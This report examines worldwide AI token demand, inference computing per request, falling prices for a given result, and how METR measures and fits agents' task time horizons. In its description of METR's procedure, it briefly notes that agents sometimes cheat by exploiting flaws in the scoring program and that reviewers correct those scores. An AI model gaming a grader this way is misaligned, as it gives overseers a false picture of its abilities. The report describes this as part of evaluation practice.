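Epoch AI gives the range as 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens a second. Exponential View's estimate of the world's current total includes 0.2 billion output tokens a second if the ratio of input to output is 25 to one, or 0.6 billion if it is eight to one. Programmers alone would use somewhere between a third and nearly all of the world's estimated output tokens at the low end of Epoch AI's range, and at least seven times as many at the high end.

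The high end is hard to defend as an estimate of demand at current prices. Apple's figure is a limit rather than an average, and it applies to only some of its engineers. If 14.1 million programmers each spent $300 every working day, they would spend about $1.1 trillion a year, more than 35 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in April 2026. That is $78,000 per programmer, more than many of them earn. A few employers spend at this level, and OpenAI's researchers average about $600 a day, but they work for a company that makes its own tokens. If every programmer matched Meta's average, the total would still be about $300 billion a year at Opus 4.7 prices. At Kimi K2.6 prices it would be about $60 billion, which is easier to believe.

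Meta's average covers all employees, including lawyers and recruiters, so its programmers probably use more than 1 million output tokens a day. But Meta is far from a typical company. Pichai said in July that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. At its rate in that one month, Meta processes a trillion in half a day. A small number of people can also account for much of a company's total. Sam Altman said OpenAI's heaviest internal user consumes about 100 billion tokens a month, according to TechNews' *奧特曼曝 OpenAI 內部 token 用量冠軍，每月消耗 1,000 億 token* (2026). That is around 140 times Meta's average, and 600 such people would use as much as all of Meta.

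The low estimate depends heavily on the ratio of input to output tokens. At eight to one, Meta's 60 trillion tokens would include 2.6 million output tokens per employee per day, and the low estimate would rise to 0.43 billion a second. At 128 to one, the ratio Epoch AI uses for long agent sessions, the low estimate would fall to 0.03 billion a second.

This also affects Epoch AI's warning that the newest Nvidia chips would struggle to meet potential demand from programmers if requests were that long. The upper estimate of that demand, 4 billion tokens a second, assumes 25 input tokens for each output token. With 128 input tokens, much more of the $300 would go on input, and at the prices implied by Epoch AI's figures it would buy only about 6.7 million output tokens a day. The upper estimate would then fall to 1.1 billion tokens a second. That is still about twice the inference capacity Epoch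 AI calculates for such requests, rather than eight times.

The number of programmers is a smaller source of error. Estimates range from 20 million to 50 million, which would lower the results by a third or raise them by two thirds. The 47% share of programmers who use AI daily is from mid-2025 and has probably risen since, but even if every programmer used AI daily, the totals would only about double. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a day also counts as a daily user, and would have to change their habits a great deal to reach Meta's average. The estimate also leaves out everyone who isn't a programmer.

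### Token use that employers encourage

Employees rarely pay for the tokens they use, and some employers have pushed them to use more, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Extrapolating from companies like Meta is therefore less reliable, because it assumes that staff use tokens because the work is worth the cost. Uber encouraged and rewarded tokenmaxxing, spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped staff spending, according to ITPro. Accenture told employees to stop using AI for basic tasks after staff outside its engineering teams ran up costs on jobs such as turning PDFs into slides. Pichai said in May that many companies were already using up their token budgets for the year.

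An overspent budget can mean that staff found more good uses for AI than the finance department expected, or that they wasted tokens because nobody was checking. The caps at Uber and Accenture show that the employers, at least, did not think all of the use was worth its price. Demand at current prices is the amount of use employers will keep paying for, which can be well below what employees use without a limit.

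Google's internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than 3 trillion a day by May. That is at least 90 trillion a month, 50% more than Meta. Google needs only the chips to supply these tokens, and it says that heavy use helped it improve its Gemini 3.5 model, so it has more reason to encourage such use than an ordinary customer does. But 90 trillion is about 3% of the 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month that Google reported for all its services, and the increase in internal use since March is far too small to explain the growth in that total.

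Nobody has published a figure for how much of the world's token use comes from employers inflating it in this way. This inflation is a bigger problem for the programmer estimate than for the provider totals, because that estimate applies the habits of a few of the world's richest companies to 14 million people, most of whom work for employers that would have to consider the cost.

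## How much computing each request uses

The amount of computing behind a token varies widely, and prices give a rough idea of the range. In data from 2020 to early 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found list prices for a million input tokens ranging from one cent to $150. Profit margins and falling prices explain some of that 15,000-fold spread, but nobody could sell a million tokens for a cent if they took as much computing as the most expensive ones. The amount of computing depends on the size of the model, how much text it reads and writes, how much of that text it has processed before, and how fast the user wants the reply.

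### Reading the input and writing the output

A model's weights are the numbers its developer adjusted during training. To process a token, chips perform multiplications and additions using these weights. They also relate the token to the ones before it, a step called attention. For attention, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and reuses them for every token that follows. Chips therefore keep them in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache.

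Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the input in parallel and fill the KV cache. In decode, they generate the output and add each new token's keys and values to the cache.

Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, and memory speed usually limits decode. A chip has to fetch each weight from memory before calculating with it. Prefill uses each fetched weight for thousands of input tokens, so calculating takes longer than fetching, while decode uses it for only one token per user. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts decode for a single user at one or two operations per byte fetched. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, can carry out 1,250 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so serving one user at a time would leave nearly all its arithmetic capacity idle.

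Providers avoid this by serving many users together in a batch, so that each weight they fetch helps produce a token for every user. Data centres also commonly run prefill and decode on separate machines, according to *HyPAIC* (2026). *SPAD* (2025) modelled both stages and found that the usual limits don't always apply, since memory can hold back prefill when the input is very short or very long, and arithmetic can hold back decode when batches are very large.

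### A worked example

Epoch AI worked through these limits for one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, on requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It assumed that each stage takes as long as the slower of its two parts:

t = max(t_arithmetic, t_data)

Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through only a small part of the network, 32 billion weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 64 billion operations per token. An input of 8,000 tokens therefore needs 512 trillion operations. The rack can do 720 quadrillion operations a second at the low precision used for the weights, so this takes 0.7 milliseconds (ms). Attention brings the total to about 1 ms per user, so a batch of B users requires about B ms of arithmetic in prefill.

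Moving the data takes less time. At half a byte per weight, the model occupies 500 gigabytes (GB), and the rack's memory can deliver 576,000 GB a second. Reading all the weights once for the whole batch therefore takes 0.87 ms. Writing the KV cache, about 0.28 GB per user, adds almost no time.

During decode, the rack reads the weights again for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 ms in total no matter how many users share the batch. It also reads every user's KV cache at each step, which adds about 0.5 ms per user over the whole reply. The arithmetic takes at most 0.5 ms per user.

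Since arithmetic units have time to spare during decode, providers use them to start processing the next batch's input, a technique called chunked prefill. If the overlap is perfect, the time for a complete batch is the larger of the total arithmetic time and the total data time:

t_batch = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) ms

Each batch yields 1,000 × B output tokens.

| Users in the batch | Time per batch | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
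|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 s | 667,000 | 333 |

In batches of up to 869 users, fetching data is the bottleneck, and an extra user adds very little time. Beyond that point, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer. With the same model, a token takes 580 times as much of the rack's time when the rack serves one user as when it serves a full batch.

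The exact crossover is uncertain even within the model, because Epoch AI first puts decode arithmetic at 0.3 ms per user but then uses 0.5 ms in the total. At 0.3 ms, the rack would reach its limit at about 1,090 users and 770,000 tokens a second.

### Checking the calculation against real runs

To estimate how much slower real racks are, Epoch AI used 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the chip and data centre research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit to the measured times, chips reach 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 ms for each token. The memory figure is low partly because it includes the time chips spend sending data to each other.

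Epoch AI's full model also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks those predictions all at once. The full model gave a little over 600,000 output tokens a second before calibration and about 400,000 after.

That may still be too high. For requests of the same size, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X* reports 13,143 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens a second. That is 946,000 tokens a second for a rack of 72 chips. This exceeds the theoretical ceiling for output, so the figure almost certainly includes input tokens. If one token in nine is output, the rack produces about 105,000 output tokens a second, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. The comparison is a little unfair, because Epoch AI allows a slower speed of 35 tokens a second per user, and the fastest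 runs in its sample used far fewer than 72 chips.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that rates chips on arithmetic, memory and the links between chips. When Epoch AI later tested the index on a newer model, Kimi K3, the measured output of Nvidia's GB300 chips was again below the calculated output, at about half, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Comparisons between types of request are probably more reliable than the absolute figures, since many of the same errors affect every type.

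The benchmark also shows that faster answers take more computing per token. SemiAnalysis measured 8,980 tokens a second per chip when each user received 64 tokens a second, 1,545 when each received 103, and 733 when each received 141. A token delivered at 141 a second takes 18 times as much chip time as one delivered at 50, mainly because fast service requires small batches.

### Why long contexts use more computing

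A long input adds work because there are more tokens to process and because each token has more earlier tokens to attend to. In Epoch AI's model,

operations per token = 2N + 2(d_k + d_v) × L × H × n

Here N is the number of weights that each token passes through, and L is the context length. The model's design fixes the other quantities: d_k and d_v are the lengths of the keys and values, H is the number of parallel attention calculations in each layer, and n is the number of layers. Doubling the input doubles the request's total for the first kind of work but quadruples its attention work, because the model compares twice as many tokens with twice as much text. *SweetSpot* (2026) explains that in decode, the computing needed for each new token rises in proportion to the context length.

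The table applies this to Kimi K2.6. The attention times for the longer inputs are the 8,000-token figure scaled up in proportion to the square of the input length. The last column divides Epoch AI's calibrated worldwide totals by the 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks they cover.

| Input tokens | Weight arithmetic in prefill | Attention arithmetic in prefill | Output tokens per second per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
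| 8,000 | 0.7 ms | 0.3 ms | 417,000 |
| 25,000 | 2.2 ms | 2.8 ms | 125,000 |
| 128,000 | 11 ms | 74 ms | 10,400 |

Attention accounts for less than a third of the arithmetic in prefill at 8,000 tokens and nearly nine tenths at 128,000. This increase is the main reason output falls by a factor of 40.

But the published totals from Google and OpenRouter count input tokens too, and on that basis the computing per token rises much less with length. A rack processes about 3.7 million tokens a second, input and output together, when requests have 8,000 input tokens, 3.3 million at 25,000 and 1.3 million at 128,000. The average token therefore takes only about 15% more rack time at 25,000 input tokens than at 8,000, but about 2.8 times as much at 128,000. The average OpenRouter request grew from 1,500 input tokens to 6,000, which would have raised prefill arithmetic per token by about a fifth. Longer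 requests take much more computing in total, but the computing per token doesn't rise much until contexts reach many tens of thousands of tokens.

These figures assume that the rack processes every request from scratch. That is reasonable for a new document but wrong for most steps in an agent's work, where the input mainly repeats earlier text.

### Signs that requests are getting heavier

Reasoning models, which handled more than half of OpenRouter's tokens by the end of 2025, add output tokens that users often don't see. Output tokens take the most computing. If Kimi K2.6 wrote 9,000 tokens of reasoning before its 1,000-token answer, the request's token count would only double, from 9,000 to 18,000, but its computing would increase about fivefold. In Epoch AI's uncalibrated model, the whole original request takes 1.5 ms of the rack's time in a full batch, while reading the KV cache for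 the longer request would alone take more than 7 ms without speculative decoding.

Newer models can match older ones with less reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 on a low-effort setting used about 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token cost more.

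The best evidence on input length comes from coding agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded agent sessions. The first set contained 393 sessions of the firm's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In tests with the model DeepSeek V4, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and the median reply had 413 output tokens. One request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens. SemiAnalysis had previously relied on requests of fixed size, such as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

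Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a lighter workload, with a mean of about 27,000 input tokens. The firm, which tests AI models and hardware, had three open-weight models fix problems in public code repositories, and cut off sessions that exceeded the recommended context length of the models under test. SemiAnalysis recorded professionals' work sessions, which could run to hundreds of exchanges, but the professionals all worked for one company that uses AI heavily. A typical agent request probably falls between the two figures.

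Neither benchmark follows the same users over time, so the difference between 27,000 and 88,000 isn't evidence that agents' requests are growing. In both, though, agents' requests are much longer than the average request on OpenRouter. Agents' share of usage has also been rising. Quilici and colleagues report that OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April 2026.

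Agents also make many requests for each task. The 500 sample sessions that Artificial Analysis gives to hardware makers contain 18,997 requests, or about 38 per session. At 27,000 input tokens per request, each session adds about a million input tokens to a provider's count. A talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* gave a range of 20 to 100 turns per task.

Some agents hand parts of a job to sub-agents that work at the same time. A sub-agent starts with a fresh context, so the chips must process its instructions with little stored work to reuse. Nobody publishes figures on how common sub-agents are. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in the period before October 2026. That growth could come from longer requests, more requests or more agents running in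 parallel.

### Reusing text the model has already read

If a provider has kept the KV cache from an agent's previous step, the chips run prefill only on what the agent has added since. The earlier text has to match exactly from the beginning, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it.

In the AgentX sessions, chips could reuse more than 95% of the input. Reusing 95% of an 88,000-token request leaves 4,400 new tokens to process. The weight arithmetic in prefill falls by 95%, but the attention arithmetic falls by only about 90%, because the new tokens come last and attend to nearly the entire text.

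Even with caching, the rack must still read the stored text from memory during decode, and memory speed limits how fast decode can run. For Kimi K2.6, a context of 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 GB, which the rack must read for every step of the reply. At the 30% memory efficiency that Epoch AI found, the rack could do this at most 38,000 times a second. If each step produces one token, that limit is nearly four times the 10,400 output tokens a second the rack manages when it has to process the whole input first. Speculative decoding could raise the limit further.

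The stored text also has to fit in memory. When Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions at once on Nvidia's B300 chips, 91% of the input was already in the chips' own memory. On B200 chips, which have less memory, the figure was only 73%, even with about half as many sessions, and nearly 20% more of the input came from the servers' ordinary memory. Fetching text from there is slower than using the chips' own memory but faster than recomputing it. In one test, reloading 32,000 tokens took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing them took 2.5 seconds.

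How much caching saves depends heavily on software. AMD's inference program ATOM at first reused only 5.6% of the input in the AgentX sessions, because it found most of the matching text and then discarded the match. Fixing this raised the share to 96.45% and cut the number of tokens needing prefill about 27-fold, even though the sessions contained the same tokens.

### Getting more tokens from the same chips

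Speculative decoding works because, when memory is the bottleneck, checking several guessed tokens takes little longer than producing one. The large model fetches its weights once and accepts the guesses that match the tokens it would have produced. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed for a given batch size but raises total output only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

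The gain can be far larger for users who want fast replies. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports a test of a variant in which the large model makes the guesses itself. At 150 tokens a second per user, it cut the cost on GB300 chips from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, a factor of 21. At that speed a chip can serve only a few users at once, so it spends most of its time fetching weights. The factor of 21 doesn't apply to slower, cheaper service. Artificial Analysis says that labs and providers already use speculative decoding and cache reuse in production, so the gain from adopting them can't be repeated.

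Model design also affects computing per token. Kimi K2.6 uses about 3% of its weights for each token, so it does only about 3% of the weight arithmetic of a conventional model its size. It also stores its keys and values in compressed form, which reduces memory traffic but requires three to four times as much attention arithmetic during decoding. Qwen3.5 replaces ordinary attention in some layers with a method whose memory use doesn't grow with the context.

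Growth in model size works against these savings. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion weights to process each token, about 50% more than Kimi K2.6. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in total, nearly three times as many as its predecessor. Quilici and colleagues believe Anthropic's largest models are in the same range.

Some of the clearest efficiency measurements come from software changes tested on unchanged chips. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, making the chips alternate more often between prefill and decode raised output in the AgentX test by 141%, but it also raised the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds, which few interactive users would accept. Separately, stopping the software from preparing new code for each context length raised output by about 27%. These gains can't simply be multiplied together, because each came from a particular combination of chip, model and workload.

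### The falling price of a given result

Efficiency can also mean getting the same result from a smaller model or fewer tokens. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) has the latest estimate of this. For five tests of mathematics, science and game skills, it calculates the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score, including the cost of the model's reasoning. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one extreme case, scoring 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question with GPT-5.6 Luna.

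The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, which disappears once competitors catch up. If so, some of the fall comes from lower profit margins, with no change in the computing used. OpenAI's July 2026 price cut for Luna immediately affected this kind of measure, whether or not the cost of serving the model had changed.

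*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and tried to separate the causes. Among open-weight models, where many sellers compete and margins should be thin, it estimated that cheaper hardware lowered the price about 1.3-fold a year and better algorithms about 3-fold. For the science questions, the estimate for algorithms was 3.22-fold, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75, as quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Hardware may have improved faster since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

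| Estimate | Annual rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13× | Lowest price of a given test score |
| *The Price of Progress*, all causes | 5–10× | Price of a given test score |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath comparison | about 5× (3× in eight months) | Price of one test score with two OpenAI models |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | about 4× (more than 60× in three years) | Median list price per token |
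| *The Price of Progress*, algorithms only | about 3× | Price of a given test score, adjusted for hardware |
| Epoch AI, *Trends in AI* | 1.49× | Chip performance per dollar |

None of these rates measures computing directly. The 3-fold estimate comes closest, and research on training gives it some support. The same paper on the intelligence explosion cites a finding that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. Removing chip improvements of 1.49-fold a year would lower Roodman and Bye's 13-fold rate to about 9-fold, but the lower rate would still include changes in profit margins.

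Test scores may also exaggerate the savings on real work. Developers can train small models to score highly on well-known tests, and Epoch AI warns that small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to be more brittle. The 13-fold rate also depends on customers always switching to the cheapest adequate model, an assumption that Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists among the study's limitations.

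Dividing the growth in tokens by 13, or even by 3, would understate the growth in computing. Those rates describe the saving on work that stays the same, but OpenRouter's customers kept moving to better models in 2025, and much of the growth in tokens has come from work that older models could not do.

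## How the length of tasks AI can complete is measured

METR tracks how quickly AI agents are becoming capable of new work. It times human experts on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length, in expert working time, at which an agent's predicted success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. This length is called the agent's time horizon. It reflects how hard a task is for a person, not how long the agent runs.

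In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon of the best models was growing about 3.3× a year. Its latest estimate, from November 2026, is about 10× a year. The increase comes partly from faster progress and partly from changes in the tasks and dates METR used.

### Timing people and running agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of programming work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97, mostly from a collection called HCAST, ranged from one minute to about 30 hours. For example, looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The remaining seven were machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench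 collection, which take about eight hours each. A program scores every task.

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. If three people need 1, 2 and 8 hours, the ordinary average is 3.7 hours but the geometric mean is 2.5 hours.

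Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since many of the people who failed would have needed more time. But METR thinks its times are too long overall, because the contractors lack the background an employee would have. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few of METR's own software issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours.

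To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns their results. Staff adjust this set-up on a small group of practice tasks, then run the agent six times on each test task, within a limit on tokens and time. Software and staff look for runs in which the agent cheated, such as by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and reviewers correct those scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

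### Fitting the curve

METR's standard method assumes that an agent's chance of success falls in a regular way as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the assumption as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes an expert t minutes. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The log-odds fall by β each time the task length doubles, and α sets their overall level for that agent.

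Suppose an imaginary agent attempts ten tasks of each of four lengths, six times each.

| Task length | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 55 | 92% | 2.40 |
| 1 hour | 46 | 77% | 1.19 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 50% | 0 |
| 16 hours | 14 | 23% | −1.19 |

Each fourfold increase in length, which is two doublings, lowers the log-odds by about 1.2, so β is 0.6. The log-odds are zero at 240 minutes, so the 50% time horizon is four hours and α is 0.6 × log₂ 240, or 4.74. At 80% success the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so log₂ t = (4.74 − 1.39)/0.6 ≈ 5.6 and t is about 48 minutes. The 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found for real models.

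Real results are less regular, so METR uses logistic regression, which finds the curve that best predicts the successes and failures. METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and runs. It then plots the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and the slope of the best-fitting straight line gives the doubling time.

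An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may complete some of them every time and others never. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its estimated horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the agents in Nguyen and Fithian's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than one run of each of six different tasks, and METR can't make its estimates much more precise only by running each task more often.

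### The doubling time and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the larger set, the horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 131 days.

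METR updated the tasks again on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update added tasks far longer than the earlier ones and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Annual growth factor |
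|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| Version 1.0 tasks | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Version 1.1 tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Version 1.0 tasks | since 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| Version 1.1 tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10× |

Estimated growth depends more on the starting year than on the set of tasks. Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 more than doubles the annual growth factor with either set, while switching to the newer tasks raises it by half to two thirds. Growth over the full period since 2019 hardly changed when METR added the new tasks, but METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models and kept its earlier estimates for the oldest ones.

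The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for old models and raising those for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for choosing them. Part of the apparent speed-up between March 2025 and January 2026 therefore comes from the revision.

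The evidence for a further speed-up during 2026 is weaker. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* had already estimated tenfold growth a year from the January data. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once a large share of compute spending was going to reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts. METR's November estimate shows no sign of that slowdown.

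In Kinniment and colleagues' robustness checks, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but individual models' horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. Both can be true because multiplying every model's horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress. A 10% error in the doubling time would put annual growth between 8× and 13×.

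### Readings above 16 hours

METR can accurately estimate the length of tasks an agent can complete only if its test set includes some tasks that the agent usually solves and some that it usually fails. As agents improve, tasks that they usually fail become scarce. The table gives selected estimates, the first five from January 2026 and the last from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

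| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model failed few of the long tasks. The post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. The estimate of where its success rate falls to 50% therefore depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

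One such estimate can change the apparent pace of progress. Lee puts OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, at 40 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed 14 months later, and its 12-hour estimate implies that task length grew about 12× a year between the two. Even if the figure for o1 is exact, the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 implies growth of less than 6× a year, and the upper end about 50×. METR's trend line uses many models, so it is much steadier than a comparison of two, but the newest models have the widest intervals and the most influence on whether growth seems to be speeding up.

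Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more when few tasks are hard enough to challenge a model. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting error, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The first five estimates in the table predate this correction. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress, so it matters more when comparing rival models than for the long-run trend.

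The choice of scaffold made a difference of similar size. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new set-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The longer tasks in the November update address this problem. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached 40 hours by mid-August, so the reported working week roughly fits the existing trend.

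### Expert guesses in place of measured times

In version 1.1, METR increased the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from 6 (43%) to 5 (16%). It used estimates for the others. Across all 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian put the share without a valid human timing at 29%.

An error in the estimated length of the longest tasks can affect the whole curve. Suppose the 16-hour tasks in the worked example would have taken an expert 32 hours. Refitting the curve to the same successes and failures raises the 50% horizon from 4 hours to about 5.1. It also lowers the 80% horizon from 48 minutes to about 45, even though the agent's results on short tasks are the same.

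Errors in the guessed times for long tasks mainly affect the horizons of recent models, because old models fail nearly all of these tasks whatever their length. The errors therefore change the measured growth rate. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the horizon doubled about 6.5 times in 32 months, or once every 4.9 months. If guessed times had made Opus 4.5's horizon twice as long as it should be, the correct doubling time between these two models would be 5.8 months. Annual growth would then be 4.2× instead of 5.4×, which is still faster than the 3.3× of the original trend.

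### Whether equal jumps are equally hard

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the two jumps are equally hard for AI. They reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models with item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate question difficulty and student ability at the same time. A task counts as difficult if only the strongest models solve it, however long it takes a person.

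They then replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, they repeatedly fitted it to about four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

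Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals, but for the strongest models the two methods gave nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart.

Their finding makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive but explains little of the faster growth that followed. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1 in 21 months, mostly inside the flat region. It then grew faster, from 40 minutes to 12 hours, in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

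*BRIDGE* (2026) found a strong linear relationship in METR's data between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. Even with such a good overall fit, there could be a middle range where difficulty barely rises with human time. Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's horizons tracked their own measure of model ability almost perfectly. So METR's chart may show models' relative ability well even where the conversion into human hours is wrong.

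They warn that difficulty might also level off, or rise more steeply, for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where their data ended. They therefore can't confirm that the jump to a working week was as hard as earlier jumps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size. Tenfold growth in the time horizon doesn't mean that models have become ten times as capable.

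The shape of the curve for each agent matters less than the relationship between time and difficulty. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. But these horizons depend on which people set the times and which problems the models attempt, so the study treats them as summaries of one benchmark.

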